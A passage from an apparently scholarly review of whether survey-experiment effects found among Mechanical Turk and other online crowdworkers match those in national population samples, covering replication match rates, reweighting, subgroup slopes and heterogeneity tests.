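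Experiments also become classics partly because they work on many kinds of people. Researchers had already repeated the disease problem in many settings before anyone tried it on Mechanical Turk, which suggests that its effect does not depend much on who takes part. According to the selection formula, such effects should carry over even from a badly skewed sample. The early successes therefore provide little evidence about experiments on topics where people's politics, religion or age may change how they react. The evidence is also less varied than the number of replications suggests, because all four papers include the disease problem.

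Coppock and McClellan argue that if a theory is supposed to hold for all adults, then adults on Lucid are a fair test of it, whether or not the effect among them equals the national average. On this view, many researchers don't need to know the population effect. This is a reasonable defence of using convenience samples to test theories, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the public would respond to a correction. The death-panel experiment shows the difficulty. Coppock and McClellan had judged beforehand that the theory applied to English-speaking American adults, and afterwards they suggested that it might need updating.

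A better test would include experiments not chosen for their strong effects, with a population sample for each. Mullinix and colleagues did this with their 20 TESS experiments, and Coppock later did the same in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*.

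## Survey experiments run on both Mechanical Turk and national samples

Mullinix and colleagues made two such comparisons. In late 2012 they ran three experiments simultaneously on five samples. They also used Mechanical Turk to repeat 20 experiments that TESS had already run on its national panel.

### Three experiments on five samples

All three experiments tested framing, the idea that stressing one side of an issue changes people's opinion of it. One was the Aryan Nation rally experiment. In another, a control group read how much student debt Americans owed, while others read an argument that repaying a loan is the borrower's responsibility. Everyone then said whether they supported forgiving student debt. The third was about the DREAM Act, a proposed law to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Some people read an argument that immigrants burden society, and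 a control group read nothing.

Besides the TESS sample, Mullinix and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers for 50 cents each, students for course credit and university staff for $15. They also approached voters leaving polling places in Evanston, Illinois, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, who filled in a paper form for $5. The table gives average support in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change the argument produced.

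| Sample | Loan forgiveness: control | Effect | Rally: control | Effect | DREAM Act: control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESS | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.44 | +0.15 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.69 | −0.20 | 0.52 | +0.17 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| Students | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| University staff | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.52 | +0.13 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Voters leaving the polls | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0.82 | +0.02 |

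(For the loan and DREAM Act experiments, the appendix with these averages has the labels of the two conditions reversed.)

In the loan experiment, among respondents who were not given the argument, all four convenience samples supported forgiveness more than the national sample did, by about 0.2. The argument lowered support in every sample, and none of its effects in the convenience samples differed reliably from its effect in the national sample.

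In the DREAM Act experiment, by contrast, workers and the national sample started from almost the same level of support, but the argument moved the workers only half as far. Mullinix and colleagues count the two effects as similar, and chance could explain the difference of 0.09, which has a standard error of about 0.06. But only 133 members of the national sample took part in this comparison, so even if the workers' true effect were half the national one, the test would probably miss the difference.

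The free-speech passage raised tolerance of the rally in four samples but not among voters leaving the polls, the only group in which an argument did not change opinion. Mullinix and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since voters in the control group were already very tolerant, possibly because they had just exercised their own right to vote.

The averages give only limited support to the explanation that voters had hit a ceiling. Their control average was 0.63, while students averaged 0.69 and workers 0.68 after reading the passage, so voters had room to move up the scale. A strict ceiling would require many voters to have chosen "definitely allow" without reading the passage, which can't be determined from an average. People who had just voted may instead have already had political rights in mind, so that the passage gave them no new reason for tolerance. That would be earlier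 exposure to an argument, as in the casino experiment.

A ceiling effect can't explain the voters' answers on the DREAM Act, because that argument pushed opinion down and the voters' support, which started at 0.82, had plenty of room to fall. The students' support started higher and fell by 0.17. Mullinix and colleagues have no definite explanation for this result. The voters differed from the other samples in where, when and how they answered as well as in who they were, so the two failures can't be attributed to the sample alone.

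### Twenty TESS experiments repeated on workers

For their second study, Mullinix and colleagues wanted a broad set of experiments, but a random draw from the TESS archive wasn't practical. Instead, they selected experiments that were fairly recent, had no more than 4,000 respondents, targeted the general population and were simple enough for them to program. They excluded any whose result they expected to depend on the date. They used all 20 that remained, whether or not TESS had found a significant effect, which avoids the main weakness of the classic replications.

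The topics included the interrogation of terrorism suspects, women's last names after marriage, the disclosure of medical errors and the format of school performance data. More than 9,500 workers took part and read the same wording as the TESS respondents. For each experiment, Mullinix and colleagues compared the control group with the first treatment group on the first question after the treatment. In 16 experiments, they could also compare the control group with a second treatment group, which brought the total to 36 effects.

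Of the 36 effects compared, 29 (80.6%) matched, meaning that the effect was significant in the same direction in both samples or significant in neither. The other seven were significant in only one sample. No effect was significant in both samples but in opposite directions.

Mullinix and colleagues also tested directly whether the effects differed in size. They found significant differences in four of the 20 effects of the first treatments and in none of the 16 effects of the second treatments. If the true effects were identical, chance alone would produce about one such difference in the first set and about two in all 36. The table shows those four experiments and three others, each in the units of its own answer scale. The last column gives the effect after reweighting.

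| Experiment | Control, TESS | Control, workers | Effect, TESS | Effect, workers | Effect, reweighted workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage foreclosures* | 5.77 | 5.93 | −0.57 | −1.10 | −1.12 |
| Political equality* | 2.59 | 2.02 | −0.69 | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| International law* | 3.47 | 3.60 | −0.67 | −1.17 | −1.44 |
| Party labels* | 2.85 | 2.89 | −0.22 | +0.41 | −0.02 |
| "With God on Our Side" | 3.57 | 2.64 | +0.67 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
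| Measuring ideology | 4.15 | 3.24 | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.52 |
| Last names after marriage | 3.02 | 3.02 | −0.12 | −0.05 | +0.34 |

*Effects before reweighting differed significantly between the samples.

In these experiments, whether the two samples matched on significance had almost no relation to whether their effects were similar in size. The foreclosure experiment counts as a match although the effect among workers was almost twice the national one. The second treatment in the international law experiment counts as a mismatch although the effects were −0.24 and −0.20, because they fell just on either side of the significance threshold. Of the seven mismatches, only the party-label experiment had effects that differed significantly between the samples. Its two estimates also had opposite signs, though the national one was not significant.

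The control groups' averages poorly predicted which effects would replicate. In three of the four experiments where the effects differed reliably between samples, the control groups gave similar answers. In the ideology experiment, the control averages differed by 0.91, but the effects differed by only 0.12.

Across all 20 experiments, however, the appendix gives some support to the idea that treatment effects carry over between samples better than average responses do. In 14 experiments, the control group's average differed more between the samples than the first treatment's effect did. The effect differed more in five, and the differences were equal in one. Sampling error alone would tend to make the effects differ more, because each effect combines the errors of two averages.

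Effects matched more closely across the samples than control averages did, but the advantage is smaller than the count suggests. The median gap between the samples was about 0.12 for effects and 0.15 for control averages. A gap of 0.12 is about half the size of the typical effect in the TESS sample. It is also roughly what chance would produce if the true effects were identical, so most of these experiments were too small to establish that the effects were close in size. In "With God on Our Side", for example, the effect among Mechanical Turk workers was a quarter of the size of the national one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

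Worker inattention is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Two of the 20 experiments included questions checking whether people had taken in the treatment, and workers answered these correctly more often than TESS respondents did.

### Reweighting the workers

Researchers usually analyse Mechanical Turk data without weights, as Mullinix and colleagues did in their main comparison. They then tried weighting the workers to match the US population on sex, age, race, education and region. This removed two of the seven mismatches, including the one in the party-label experiment, where the workers' effect went from +0.41 to −0.02. But in the experiments on ideology and last names, where the samples had agreed, weighting reversed the workers' effects and moved them further from the national ones.

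Weighting can bring the workers' control average closer to the national one while making their estimate of the treatment effect less accurate. In the ideology experiment, it moved their control average from 3.24 to 3.56, closer to the national 4.15, but changed their effect from +0.09 to −0.52, when the national effect was +0.21. The same happened to a lesser degree in "With God on Our Side", where the control average rose from 2.64 to 3.06, closer to the national 3.57, but the effect shrank from an already low 0.16 to 0.06.

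Part of the reason is that few workers belonged to some groups. Only about 1% had not finished high school, compared with 12% of the population, and under 5% were 60 or older, compared with 26%. In an experiment with 1,000 workers, weighting would therefore make about a dozen people without a high-school diploma count as 120. Random assignment splits that dozen between the conditions, and if those in one condition give unusual answers, the weighted effect changes a lot. The weighted samples were also smaller because some workers hadn't given the information needed for weighting. The few older or less educated people on Mechanical Turk may also differ from others of their age or education, but Mullinix and colleagues' trial can't separate this explanation from the small number of workers in these groups.

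### Match rates and correlations

In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock repeated 12 further studies with Mechanical Turk workers between January and September 2015. Seven came from TESS. The other five had appeared in leading journals and had data or full summaries available. Most of the treatments were meant to persuade people about policies such as gun control, immigration, the death penalty and free trade.

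Not all of the original studies used national population samples. Coppock lists one that surveyed adults in Kansas in 1999 and another that surveyed white residents of the Minneapolis–St Paul area in 1998. Two others drew respondents from the survey firm Bovitz and from YouGov's volunteer panel. A Mechanical Turk result could therefore differ from the original because of the location or a gap of up to 17 years, as well as because the respondents were crowdworkers.

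The 12 studies gave 40 pairs of effects. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant among Mechanical Turk workers, all in the same direction. Of the 15 that were not significant originally, 11 were again not significant. By the rule Mullinix and colleagues used, 29 of the 40 effects (72.5%) matched.

Coppock considers this match rate a crude measure because it depends on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. If two studies test the same true effect and each has 80% power, a common target, both will detect it 64% of the time and both will miss it 4% of the time, so their results will match in only 68% of cases. If each study has a 1% chance of detecting the effect, their results will match about 98% of the time, because almost every result will be null. A rate of 72.5% is thus compatible with identical effects,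 and a much higher rate could mean that the studies were too small to detect anything.

Coppock therefore prefers the correlation between the two sets of effects, which doesn't depend on a significance threshold. To put the effects on a common scale, Coppock divided each by the standard deviation of the original control group. The correlation across the 40 pairs was 0.85. For Mullinix and colleagues' experiments it was 0.75, a figure they gave Coppock privately. Sampling error tends to lower these correlations, so the true effects are probably more closely related than 0.85 suggests.

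But a uniform change in size doesn't affect a correlation, which would be a perfect 1 even if every effect among workers were exactly half the original. Effects may have shrunk in roughly this way, since the median worker effect in Coppock's data was 66% of the original, according to a later paper he co-authored. Some of the 40 effects are also positive and others negative, so two samples that agreed only on the direction of each effect would already show a substantial correlation. And the 40 pairs are not independent tests, since one study supplied nine of them.

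The median of 66% may reflect publication bias rather than weaker reactions among workers. Journals favour significant results, and a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to reach significance, so repeating a published study tends to give a smaller estimate even on the same kind of sample. One way to check is to repeat a study on both workers and a new national sample in the same year.

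Coppock also ran three of the studies on new national samples, which gave ten effects to compare. The workers' results correlated at 0.96 with those from the new national samples and at 0.90 with those from the original ones. The new and original national samples correlated at 0.85, so two national samples from different years agreed no better than a worker sample and a national sample from the same year. With only ten effects from three studies, the order of these correlations could be due to chance, but the comparison gives no sign that workers were the main source of disagreement. A later *Errata* leaves the paired results unchanged but lowers the stated power of the tests Coppock had used to argue that the treatments affected most people similarly.

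Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup* describes a 2026 preprint in which Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas argue that a replication rate averaged over very different experiments has no stable scientific meaning. They are criticizing replication projects that cover whole disciplines, but the point applies here too. The 80.6% reflects the particular mix of strong, weak and absent effects in 20 TESS experiments, so it isn't the probability that the next effect found on Mechanical Turk will hold for the public.

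### Smaller effects during the pandemic

The main crowdworker data in these comparisons date from 2012 to 2015, and the people available online have changed since then. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021) ran 33 replications of 12 earlier studies between March and July 2020. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a week through Lucid, so their samples were neither Mechanical Turk workers nor random samples of the public. They tested whether effects found earlier, on various kinds of sample, still appeared among paid online volunteers in 2020.

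Ten of the 12 studies replicated by their criteria, one replicated partly, and one, on misperceptions about foreign aid, did not replicate. Of 69 effects, 65 kept the same sign, and those 65 averaged 73% of their earlier size.

That average depends heavily on a single conjoint experiment, in which people judged profiles of would-be immigrants with randomly varied attributes, including education, occupation and country of origin. This study produced 41 of the 69 effects. All 41 kept their sign, and they averaged 87% of their earlier size. According to *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*, 24 of the 28 effects in the other 11 studies kept their sign, and those 24 averaged only 48% of their earlier size. In a 2022 correction, Peyton and colleagues reported that half of the 28 differed significantly from the earlier estimates.

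Peyton and colleagues suggest inattention as a partial explanation. In an experiment on trust in government, 87% of Mechanical Turk workers passed an attention check in 2017, but only 19% of the Lucid respondents passed it in 2020. The treatment raised trust by 0.39 standard deviations among the Lucid respondents who passed, compared with 0.08 among those who failed, which was not distinguishable from zero. Respondents on phones also showed no effect, while those on computers and tablets showed a clear one.

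In other Lucid surveys from the same months, about 70% of people passed attention checks. If the treatments had no effect on the rest, the effects among attentive people averaged 73% divided by 0.70, or 104%, of their earlier size, which would explain the whole reduction. But the same division raises the 48% for the 11 other studies only to 69%, and the earlier samples must have included some inattentive people too, so inattention on this scale leaves a good part of the reduction unexplained. Published estimates tend to be too large, which probably explains some of it. Peyton and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because other researchers had already repeated most of these experiments and found larger effects than Peyton's team did.

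The 2020 Lucid sample matched the census better than the 2017 workers did because it used quotas, but far fewer of its members passed the check. Quotas don't make people read the treatment, so a demographically balanced sample can underestimate an effect that a skewed but attentive one would estimate well.

The pandemic itself seems to have mattered less. Peyton, Coppock and Huber (2020), in *Generalizability of online experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic*, rewrote the Asian disease problem so that the mayor of a US city was preparing for another coronavirus outbreak, but kept the original descriptions of the programmes. The change made little difference to the framing effect, which supports the view that Gaines's much smaller effect that year came partly from his new wording of the options.

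### Which experiments the evidence covers

All of this evidence comes from experiments that were selected in some way. The selective peer review at TESS may have removed weak ideas or improved the designs. Coppock thinks his experiments were probably of unusually high quality and advises caution in generalising from them. Peyton and colleagues left out some studies whose effects were too small for their weekly samples to detect.

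A 2015 psychology project repeated 100 experiments from three leading journals, and only about 40% replicated, with effects about half their original size. If crowdworkers fail to reproduce an effect from a literature like that, the original finding may have been wrong, so the failure is weak evidence that crowdworkers differ from the public. The filter makes disagreements between samples in the TESS comparisons easier to interpret, because most of the effects tested were probably real.

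The filter is less helpful for predicting the results of an experiment whose treatment is likely to divide people. Theory predicted different effects in different groups for the experiments in *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity* (Krupnikov and Levine, corrected 2019), and Coppock calculated a correlation of only 0.41 between their worker and YouGov results. Most of the treatments in his own set were arguments or facts about a policy, which tended to move opinion slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, in the direction of the argument.

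The good performance of Mechanical Turk samples in 2015 does not guarantee that later samples performed as well. Mullinix and colleagues warned at the time that only continued comparison with population samples could show whether workers' growing experience with surveys made their results less reliable. Mechanical Turk has since closed, so nobody can repeat the comparison there.

Few of these experiments test moral judgment. Mullinix and colleagues' 20 experiments came mainly from political science, public policy and sociology, and three came from psychology. Two of the studies that Peyton and colleagues repeated are closer to moral judgment. Joshua Knobe's experiment tests when people regard a side effect as intentional, and it replicated in 2020. The other asked people to judge nuclear and conventional military strikes with different chances of success. It replicated only in part, and two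 of its six effects reversed direction. Neither replication used a population sample, so they give only indirect evidence of how well effects on moral judgment found in crowdworkers replicate in the public.

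## Whether subgroups respond differently to the same treatment

The average effects in these comparisons could match because everyone reacts to a treatment in about the same way, or because people's reactions differ in ways unrelated to whether they join a platform. If people react alike, the result should also hold on Prolific, on Lucid or among students. If they don't, the match depends on who happened to be on Mechanical Turk in those years, and another platform might not produce it.

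Coppock and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing subgroup effects, which are the average treatment effects among people who share a trait, such as conservatives or people over 60. If everyone reacts alike, all subgroups should have the same effect apart from chance. If reactions differ in ways unrelated to who becomes a crowdworker, the subgroups that react most strongly in the national sample should also react most strongly among crowdworkers.

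### Sixteen subgroups in 27 pairs of experiments

Coppock and colleagues reanalysed 27 experiments that Mullinix's team or Coppock had repeated on Mechanical Turk. The original samples provided 37,003 responses, and the Mechanical Turk samples provided 64,742.

The studies recorded different participant traits, so Coppock and colleagues used six that nearly all of them had measured. They reduced each to two or three categories: age (18–39, 40–59, 60 and over), education (less than college, college, graduate school), gender, ideology, party and race (white or non-white). This gives 16 subgroups, which overlap, since one person can be a woman, a Republican and over 60. Some studies hadn't measured all six traits, so only 393 of the 432 possible comparisons could be made.

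In 59 of the 393 comparisons (15%), the effect in the original sample differed significantly from the effect among workers in the same subgroup. In no comparison were both effects significant with opposite signs. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences, so some of the 59 are probably real. But there are fewer than 59 separate disagreements, because an experiment with a larger average effect among workers, like the one on mortgage foreclosures, will tend to show the same gap among men, women, white people and every other subgroup.

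By the significance rule, 70% of the subgroup effects matched. In 79 of the 117 mismatches, the effect was significant only among workers. The worker sample was larger in 25 of the 27 pairs, so it was better able to detect small effects.

### Deming regression

Coppock and colleagues compared the sizes of the effects by plotting each study as a point, with a separate plot for each subgroup. The horizontal axis showed the effect among the workers, and the vertical axis showed the original effect. If the two samples agreed perfectly, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1.

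Ordinary regression, the usual way to fit a line, treats the values on the horizontal axis as exact. Here they are estimates, and their sampling error spreads the points out sideways and makes the fitted line too flat. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across studies and each estimate on the horizontal axis has a standard error of 0.1, ordinary regression would give a slope of about 0.8 when the true slope is 1. A researcher would then see a disagreement that didn't exist.

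Deming regression allows for error in both estimates. It finds the intercept a and slope b that make this sum, taken over all the studies, as small as possible:

Σ (y − a − bx)² / (s_y² + b²s_x²)

Here x and y are a study's two estimated effects, and s_x and s_y are their standard errors. The numerator is the squared vertical distance between the study's point and the line. The denominator is the squared distance expected from sampling error, so imprecise studies get less weight. If s_x is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted regression.

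Coppock and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each slope by leaving out one study at a time and measuring how much the slope changed. The table shows seven of the 16 slopes, including the lowest and the highest.

| Subgroup | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.71 | 0.37 to 1.05 |
| Graduate school | 0.72 | 0.28 to 1.15 |
| Conservatives | 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Aged 18–39 | 0.82 | 0.51 to 1.12 |
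| Independents | 0.94 | 0.19 to 1.68 |
| Aged 60 and over | 0.95 | 0.61 to 1.29 |
| Moderates | 1.01 | 0.49 to 1.53 |

Since the original effect is on the vertical axis, a slope below 1 means effects were larger among the crowdworkers. With a slope of 0.82, an effect of 0.10 among young crowdworkers corresponds to an effect of about 0.08 among young people in the original sample. Fifteen of the 16 slopes were below 1, but the subgroups overlap too much for these to count as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

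This need not conflict with the finding that the median effect in Coppock's 12 studies was a third smaller among workers, because the two figures measure different things. A median gives every effect equal weight, whereas the slope of a line depends mostly on the largest effects. The 27 studies also include the foreclosure and international law experiments from Mullinix's set, in both of which the effect was nearly twice as large among workers as in the national sample.

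Only the interval for conservatives excluded 1, and just barely. Coppock and colleagues note that this fits a common belief that conservatives on Mechanical Turk are unusual. The support is weak because about one of the 16 intervals should exclude 1 by chance even if every true slope were 1, and the slope for liberals was slightly lower than the slope for conservatives. Most of the intervals are wide enough to allow for substantial disagreement, and Coppock and colleagues decline to conclude that the slopes equal 1.

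These slopes can't separate the two explanations, because the 27 treatments varied in strength. A strong treatment tends to have a large effect on every subgroup in both samples, which is enough to produce a slope near 1 whether or not the subgroups respond differently.

### Subgroups within a single study

Coppock and colleagues therefore also plotted each study separately, with one point per subgroup. The points mostly did not form a line. The slopes were positive in 17 studies and negative in 10, and ranged from −58 to 4.7.

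A treatment that affected everyone equally would also produce this apparent failure to replicate. Suppose an argument moves every person by 0.2 standard deviations, and each subgroup has 200 people in each condition. The estimate for a subgroup then has a standard error of 0.1, so most estimates will fall between 0 and 0.4. The subgroup with the highest estimate in one sample is no more likely than any other to have the highest estimate in the second. If the estimates from the two samples are plotted against each other, the points form a shapeless cloud, and lines with very different slopes fit it about equally well. The study with a slope of −58 had an interval from −363 to 248, so its data contained almost no information about the slope.

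The points would also fail to form a line if traits affected people's reactions differently on the platform and off it, so the missing line does not prove that effects are equal. Coppock and colleagues rely mainly on the finding that, in most studies, subgroup effects clustered tightly around the average effect in both samples. They conclude that each treatment changed different people's answers by similar amounts (low effect heterogeneity), and that this is the main reason the averages matched.

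They also tested whether the pattern of subgroup effects differed between the samples. For each study they fitted two regression models. Both let the effect vary with the measured traits, but only the second let that relationship differ between the samples. The second model fitted significantly better in only two of the 27 studies, which is about what chance would produce. Those two were a study of news coverage of political polarisation and the experiment on international law.

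### A test that needs no measured traits

A subgroup comparison can detect differences in a treatment's effect only if they are related to a recorded trait. In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock used a test by Ding, Feller and Miratrix that avoids this limitation. If a treatment changes everyone's answer by the same amount, it shifts the distribution of answers without changing its shape. To check for a change in shape, the test subtracts the average from the answers in the treatment and control groups separately, then measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of people at or below each value.

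Some gap will arise by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large it would tend to be if the treatment affected everyone equally. Under that assumption, the researcher can work out the answer each person would have given in the other condition. A computer then randomly reassigns people to conditions many times and records the size of the gap each time. Because the true size of the constant effect is unknown, the researcher repeats this for every plausible size and reports the least significant result.

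Coppock found significant heterogeneity in 1 of 40 comparisons from the original studies, 8 of 40 on Mechanical Turk and none of 10 from the new national samples. Chance would produce about two in each set of 40, so it probably doesn't explain all eight among workers. Those eight don't necessarily show that workers vary more than other people, because most of the worker samples were larger, which makes the same amount of heterogeneity easier to detect. Only one comparison, from an experiment on free trade, showed heterogeneity in more than one sample.

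Coppock simulated the test with 500 people in each condition, a typical number for the Mechanical Turk studies. Coppock originally estimated the test's power at about 80% when the standard deviation of individual effects was 0.2 and about 60% when it was 0.1, both in standard deviations of the answers. Coppock's later errata lowered the stated power.

Even the original figures offer limited reassurance that participants responded uniformly. The treatments moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. If half the participants didn't react at all and the other half moved by 0.4, individual effects would have a standard deviation of 0.2. By the article's own figures, the test would miss that much variation one time in five.

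The simulation also assumed a kind of heterogeneity that is easy to detect. People who would have given higher answers without the treatment also reacted more strongly to it, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in the effects made the treated group's answers 20% more spread out than the control group's. If the effects had varied just as much but had been unrelated to people's starting opinions, the treated answers would have been only about 2% more spread out, a difference the test would rarely detect. Coppock acknowledges that the simulation is only a first approximation and may not reflect how the test performs in other cases.

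### How much heterogeneity could go unnoticed

The subgroup comparisons have low power too. The original samples averaged about 1,370 people, which leaves about 230 in each cell if they are divided equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and then between two conditions. If a treatment moved liberals by 0.3 standard deviations and conservatives by 0.1, a study of this size would fail to detect the difference about two times in three.

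Coppock and colleagues expect larger samples to reveal differences between crowdworkers and the public in how subgroups respond, but argue that the differences can't be large if only very large samples can reveal them. This is a good argument when the aim is to estimate the average effect. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 0.3 on liberals, 0.1 on conservatives, and 0.2 on average in the public. A crowdworker sample with 20 percentage points too many liberals and 20 too few conservatives would overestimate the average by 0.04, or a fifth. The argument is less convincing for someone who wants to know how conservatives would respond, because assuming that both groups respond equally would give an estimate of 0.2, twice the actual effect on conservatives.

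The average would be far off only if the sample were badly skewed or if reactions differed much more, as when a treatment persuades some people and repels others. In a dissertation based on 20 persuasion experiments, Coppock (2016) looked for groups whose opinions moved away from the information they received. He found none, whether he defined the groups by demographic traits, earlier attitudes or combinations of these. This fits with the 393 comparisons, which showed no significant opposite effects, and makes a reversal of the average unlikely for treatments of this type.

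The six traits are also coarse. Coppock and colleagues regret combining all non-white people into one category, but finer divisions left too few participants in some cases. They argue that because effects varied little across the traits they could measure, large variation across other traits is less likely. But the traits that matter may not be demographic. In Peyton and colleagues' 2020 experiment on trust in government, the treatment worked mainly on people who passed an attention check, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a table of effects by age, gender and party. In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) pursue the idea that such unmeasured traits explain why effects differ between samples.

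A crowdworker sample can also hide a moderator if it includes too few people at one end of the moderator's range. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* analyses experiments that reminded people to think about accuracy before deciding which news to share, to help them share true stories rather than false ones. The reminder helped older people more in the Lucid and YouGov samples (p = .001), but age made no detectable difference on Mechanical Turk (p = .40). A scarcity of older workers is a plausible explanation, since very few workers were over 60 in the experiments Mullinix's team ran, but the true relationship with age may also differ between the platforms.

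### Classic psychological effects among American adults

The 27 experiments mostly tested how information and arguments change social and political attitudes. Effects from other parts of psychology may vary more from person to person. In *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019) tested seven highly cited findings on randomly selected, representative samples of American adults. Two of the findings were about how other people influence someone's opinion, and five were about the mental shortcuts people use to make judgments.

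Yeager and colleagues tested seven effects in adults and found six of them, but they were notably smaller on average than in earlier studies of college students. The effects were strongest among adults who resembled those students demographically. This pattern remained after the researchers corrected the student results for publication bias.

The seventh finding concerned ease of retrieval. In the standard experiment, people recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they are. Finding many examples is hard, and the theory predicts that people take the difficulty as a sign that they are not very assertive. Yeager and colleagues did not find the effect they were looking for, and they note that nobody had replicated it with students either.

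The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether students differ from the public. A 2018 meta-analysis found a moderate effect of ease of retrieval after correcting for publication bias. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the psychology replication blog Replication Index, reanalysed the same data, giving large studies more weight than small ones, and the estimate fell almost to zero. If the effect doesn't exist in any group, a representative sample shouldn't show it either.

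The other six results are the clearest evidence against assuming that everyone reacts alike. Yeager and colleagues compared the public with students, not crowdworkers, but Mechanical Turk workers are also younger and more educated than the public. If the same traits strengthen an effect among workers, their samples will overestimate it. The slopes below 1 in the 27-pair study fit this pattern but are too uncertain to confirm it. The error would be in the effect's size, since all six effects that had replicated among students also appeared in the public.

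### People who were reluctant to join

Crowdworker samples and national panels both contain too many people who are eager to answer surveys. In *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents*, Moniz, Ramirez-Perez, Hartman and Jessee used 50 TESS experiments from 2017 to 2020 to test whether such people react to treatments differently from reluctant respondents.

Those experiments used the AmeriSpeak panel, which NORC recruits in two stages. NORC first contacts households by post and telephone and offers them $20 to join, and about 6% do. It then selects some of the remaining households at random, offers them $50 and sends interviewers to their homes. About 28% of these households join. Moniz and colleagues called people recruited in the first stage eager and people recruited in the second reluctant. On average, 38% of the participants in an experiment were reluctant.

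For each experiment, the research team estimated one main effect separately among eager and reluctant participants. To choose that effect, the team asked the researchers who had designed the studies, according to the *Appendix for Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* (2024). The team received 12 replies and relied on the published article or the original proposal for the rest. One experiment tested whether voters feel less hostile to the other party's candidate when the candidate shares their policy views. Shared views narrowed the gap in warmth between the two candidates by 0.79 standard deviations among eager participants and 0.63 among reluctant ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

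Across the 50 experiments, a Deming regression of the reluctant group's effects on the eager group's gave a slope of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.07. The slopes were also statistically compatible with 1 in all 20 subgroups that Moniz and colleagues examined. For some subgroups, this is weak evidence that reluctant and eager members react alike. The slope for political independents, for example, was about 1.5 with a standard error of almost 0.5, so reluctant independents may or may not react more strongly than eager ones.

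Reluctant participants were younger on average than eager ones (44 versus 49) and less likely to have a bachelor's degree (33% versus 40%), according to the appendix. Bilgen, Dennis and Ganesh (2019) found that adding reluctant people to the panel increased the share of moderate-to-conservative opinions in its surveys. On this panel, eagerness to join was related to participants' opinions but not systematically related to the size of treatment effects.

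The reluctant participants only partly represent people who never take part. About 72% of the households in the second stage did not join, despite the larger payment and the visits. Moniz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how such people would react. They argue that a serious error would occur only if a characteristic strongly affected how people react, predicted refusal and was nearly unrelated to the traits they measured.

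Moniz and colleagues also used a causal random forest, a machine-learning method, to look for any combination of measured traits that predicted stronger or weaker reactions. They found significant heterogeneity in 12 of the 50 experiments and emphasise that the other 38 showed none. But chance alone would produce only two or three significant results, so effects seem to vary between people in a sizeable minority of ordinary survey experiments. The reactions of eager and reluctant people differed significantly in only four of the 50, close to what chance would produce. So the second explanation, that reactions vary in ways unrelated to participation, probably accounts for some of the agreement between samples, even if Coppock and colleagues are right that low heterogeneity accounts for most of it.

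How much heterogeneity a study finds also depends on how researchers define the treatment. The appendix gives the example of party cues, in which participants learn that a politician supports a policy. If the treatment is "a Democrat supports this policy", it may raise support among Democrats and lower it among Republicans. In the party-cue experiments among the 50, researchers recorded whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party. Both parties can then react in the same way, and the heterogeneity disappears. A crowdworker sample with too many Democrats could then correctly estimate how people react to their own party's endorsement, but it would overestimate how much a Democratic endorsement raises support among the public.

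## Experiments whose effects differed between crowdworkers and the public

Results from crowdworkers are most likely to differ from the public's when a treatment affects some people and not others. Krupnikov and Levine ran four experiments, mostly with treatments of this kind, in parallel on college students, Mechanical Turk workers and a national sample of adults from YouGov's volunteer panel. The YouGov sample was closer to the public than the workers were, but it was not a population sample.

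### Students, workers and a YouGov sample

Participants had little to do in the first experiment, and the predicted effect appeared in all three samples without any division into subgroups. In the second, people read a news article, and theory predicted that it would affect Democrats but not independents or Republicans. The other two experiments tested "savviness", roughly whether people who have taken part in many studies react differently from people who haven't. Theory predicted a reaction among the inexperienced.

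Krupnikov and Levine concluded in 2014 that students and YouGov members behaved as theory predicted once the relevant moderators were taken into account, but that the crowdworkers did not. The crowdworkers departed from the predictions in the three experiments that needed more "buy-in" (willingness to engage with the task). Independent and Republican crowdworkers also seemed to react to the article. Inexperienced crowdworkers showed no clear reaction in either savviness experiment.

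The table gives the estimated effects, each on the scale used in its experiment. The last two columns give the p-value for the gap between workers and YouGov members, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two groups really reacted alike.

| Experiment and group | Students | Workers | YouGov | p, as published | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
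| News article, everyone | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.23 | <0.01 | 0.02 |
| News article, Democrats | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| News article, independents | −0.92 | 0.73 | −0.27 | <0.01 | 0.15 |
| News article, Republicans | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| First savviness experiment, experienced | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| First savviness experiment, inexperienced | −0.55 | 0.11 | −1.59 | <0.01 | <0.10 |
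| Second savviness experiment, experienced | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.42 | <0.01 | 0.21 |
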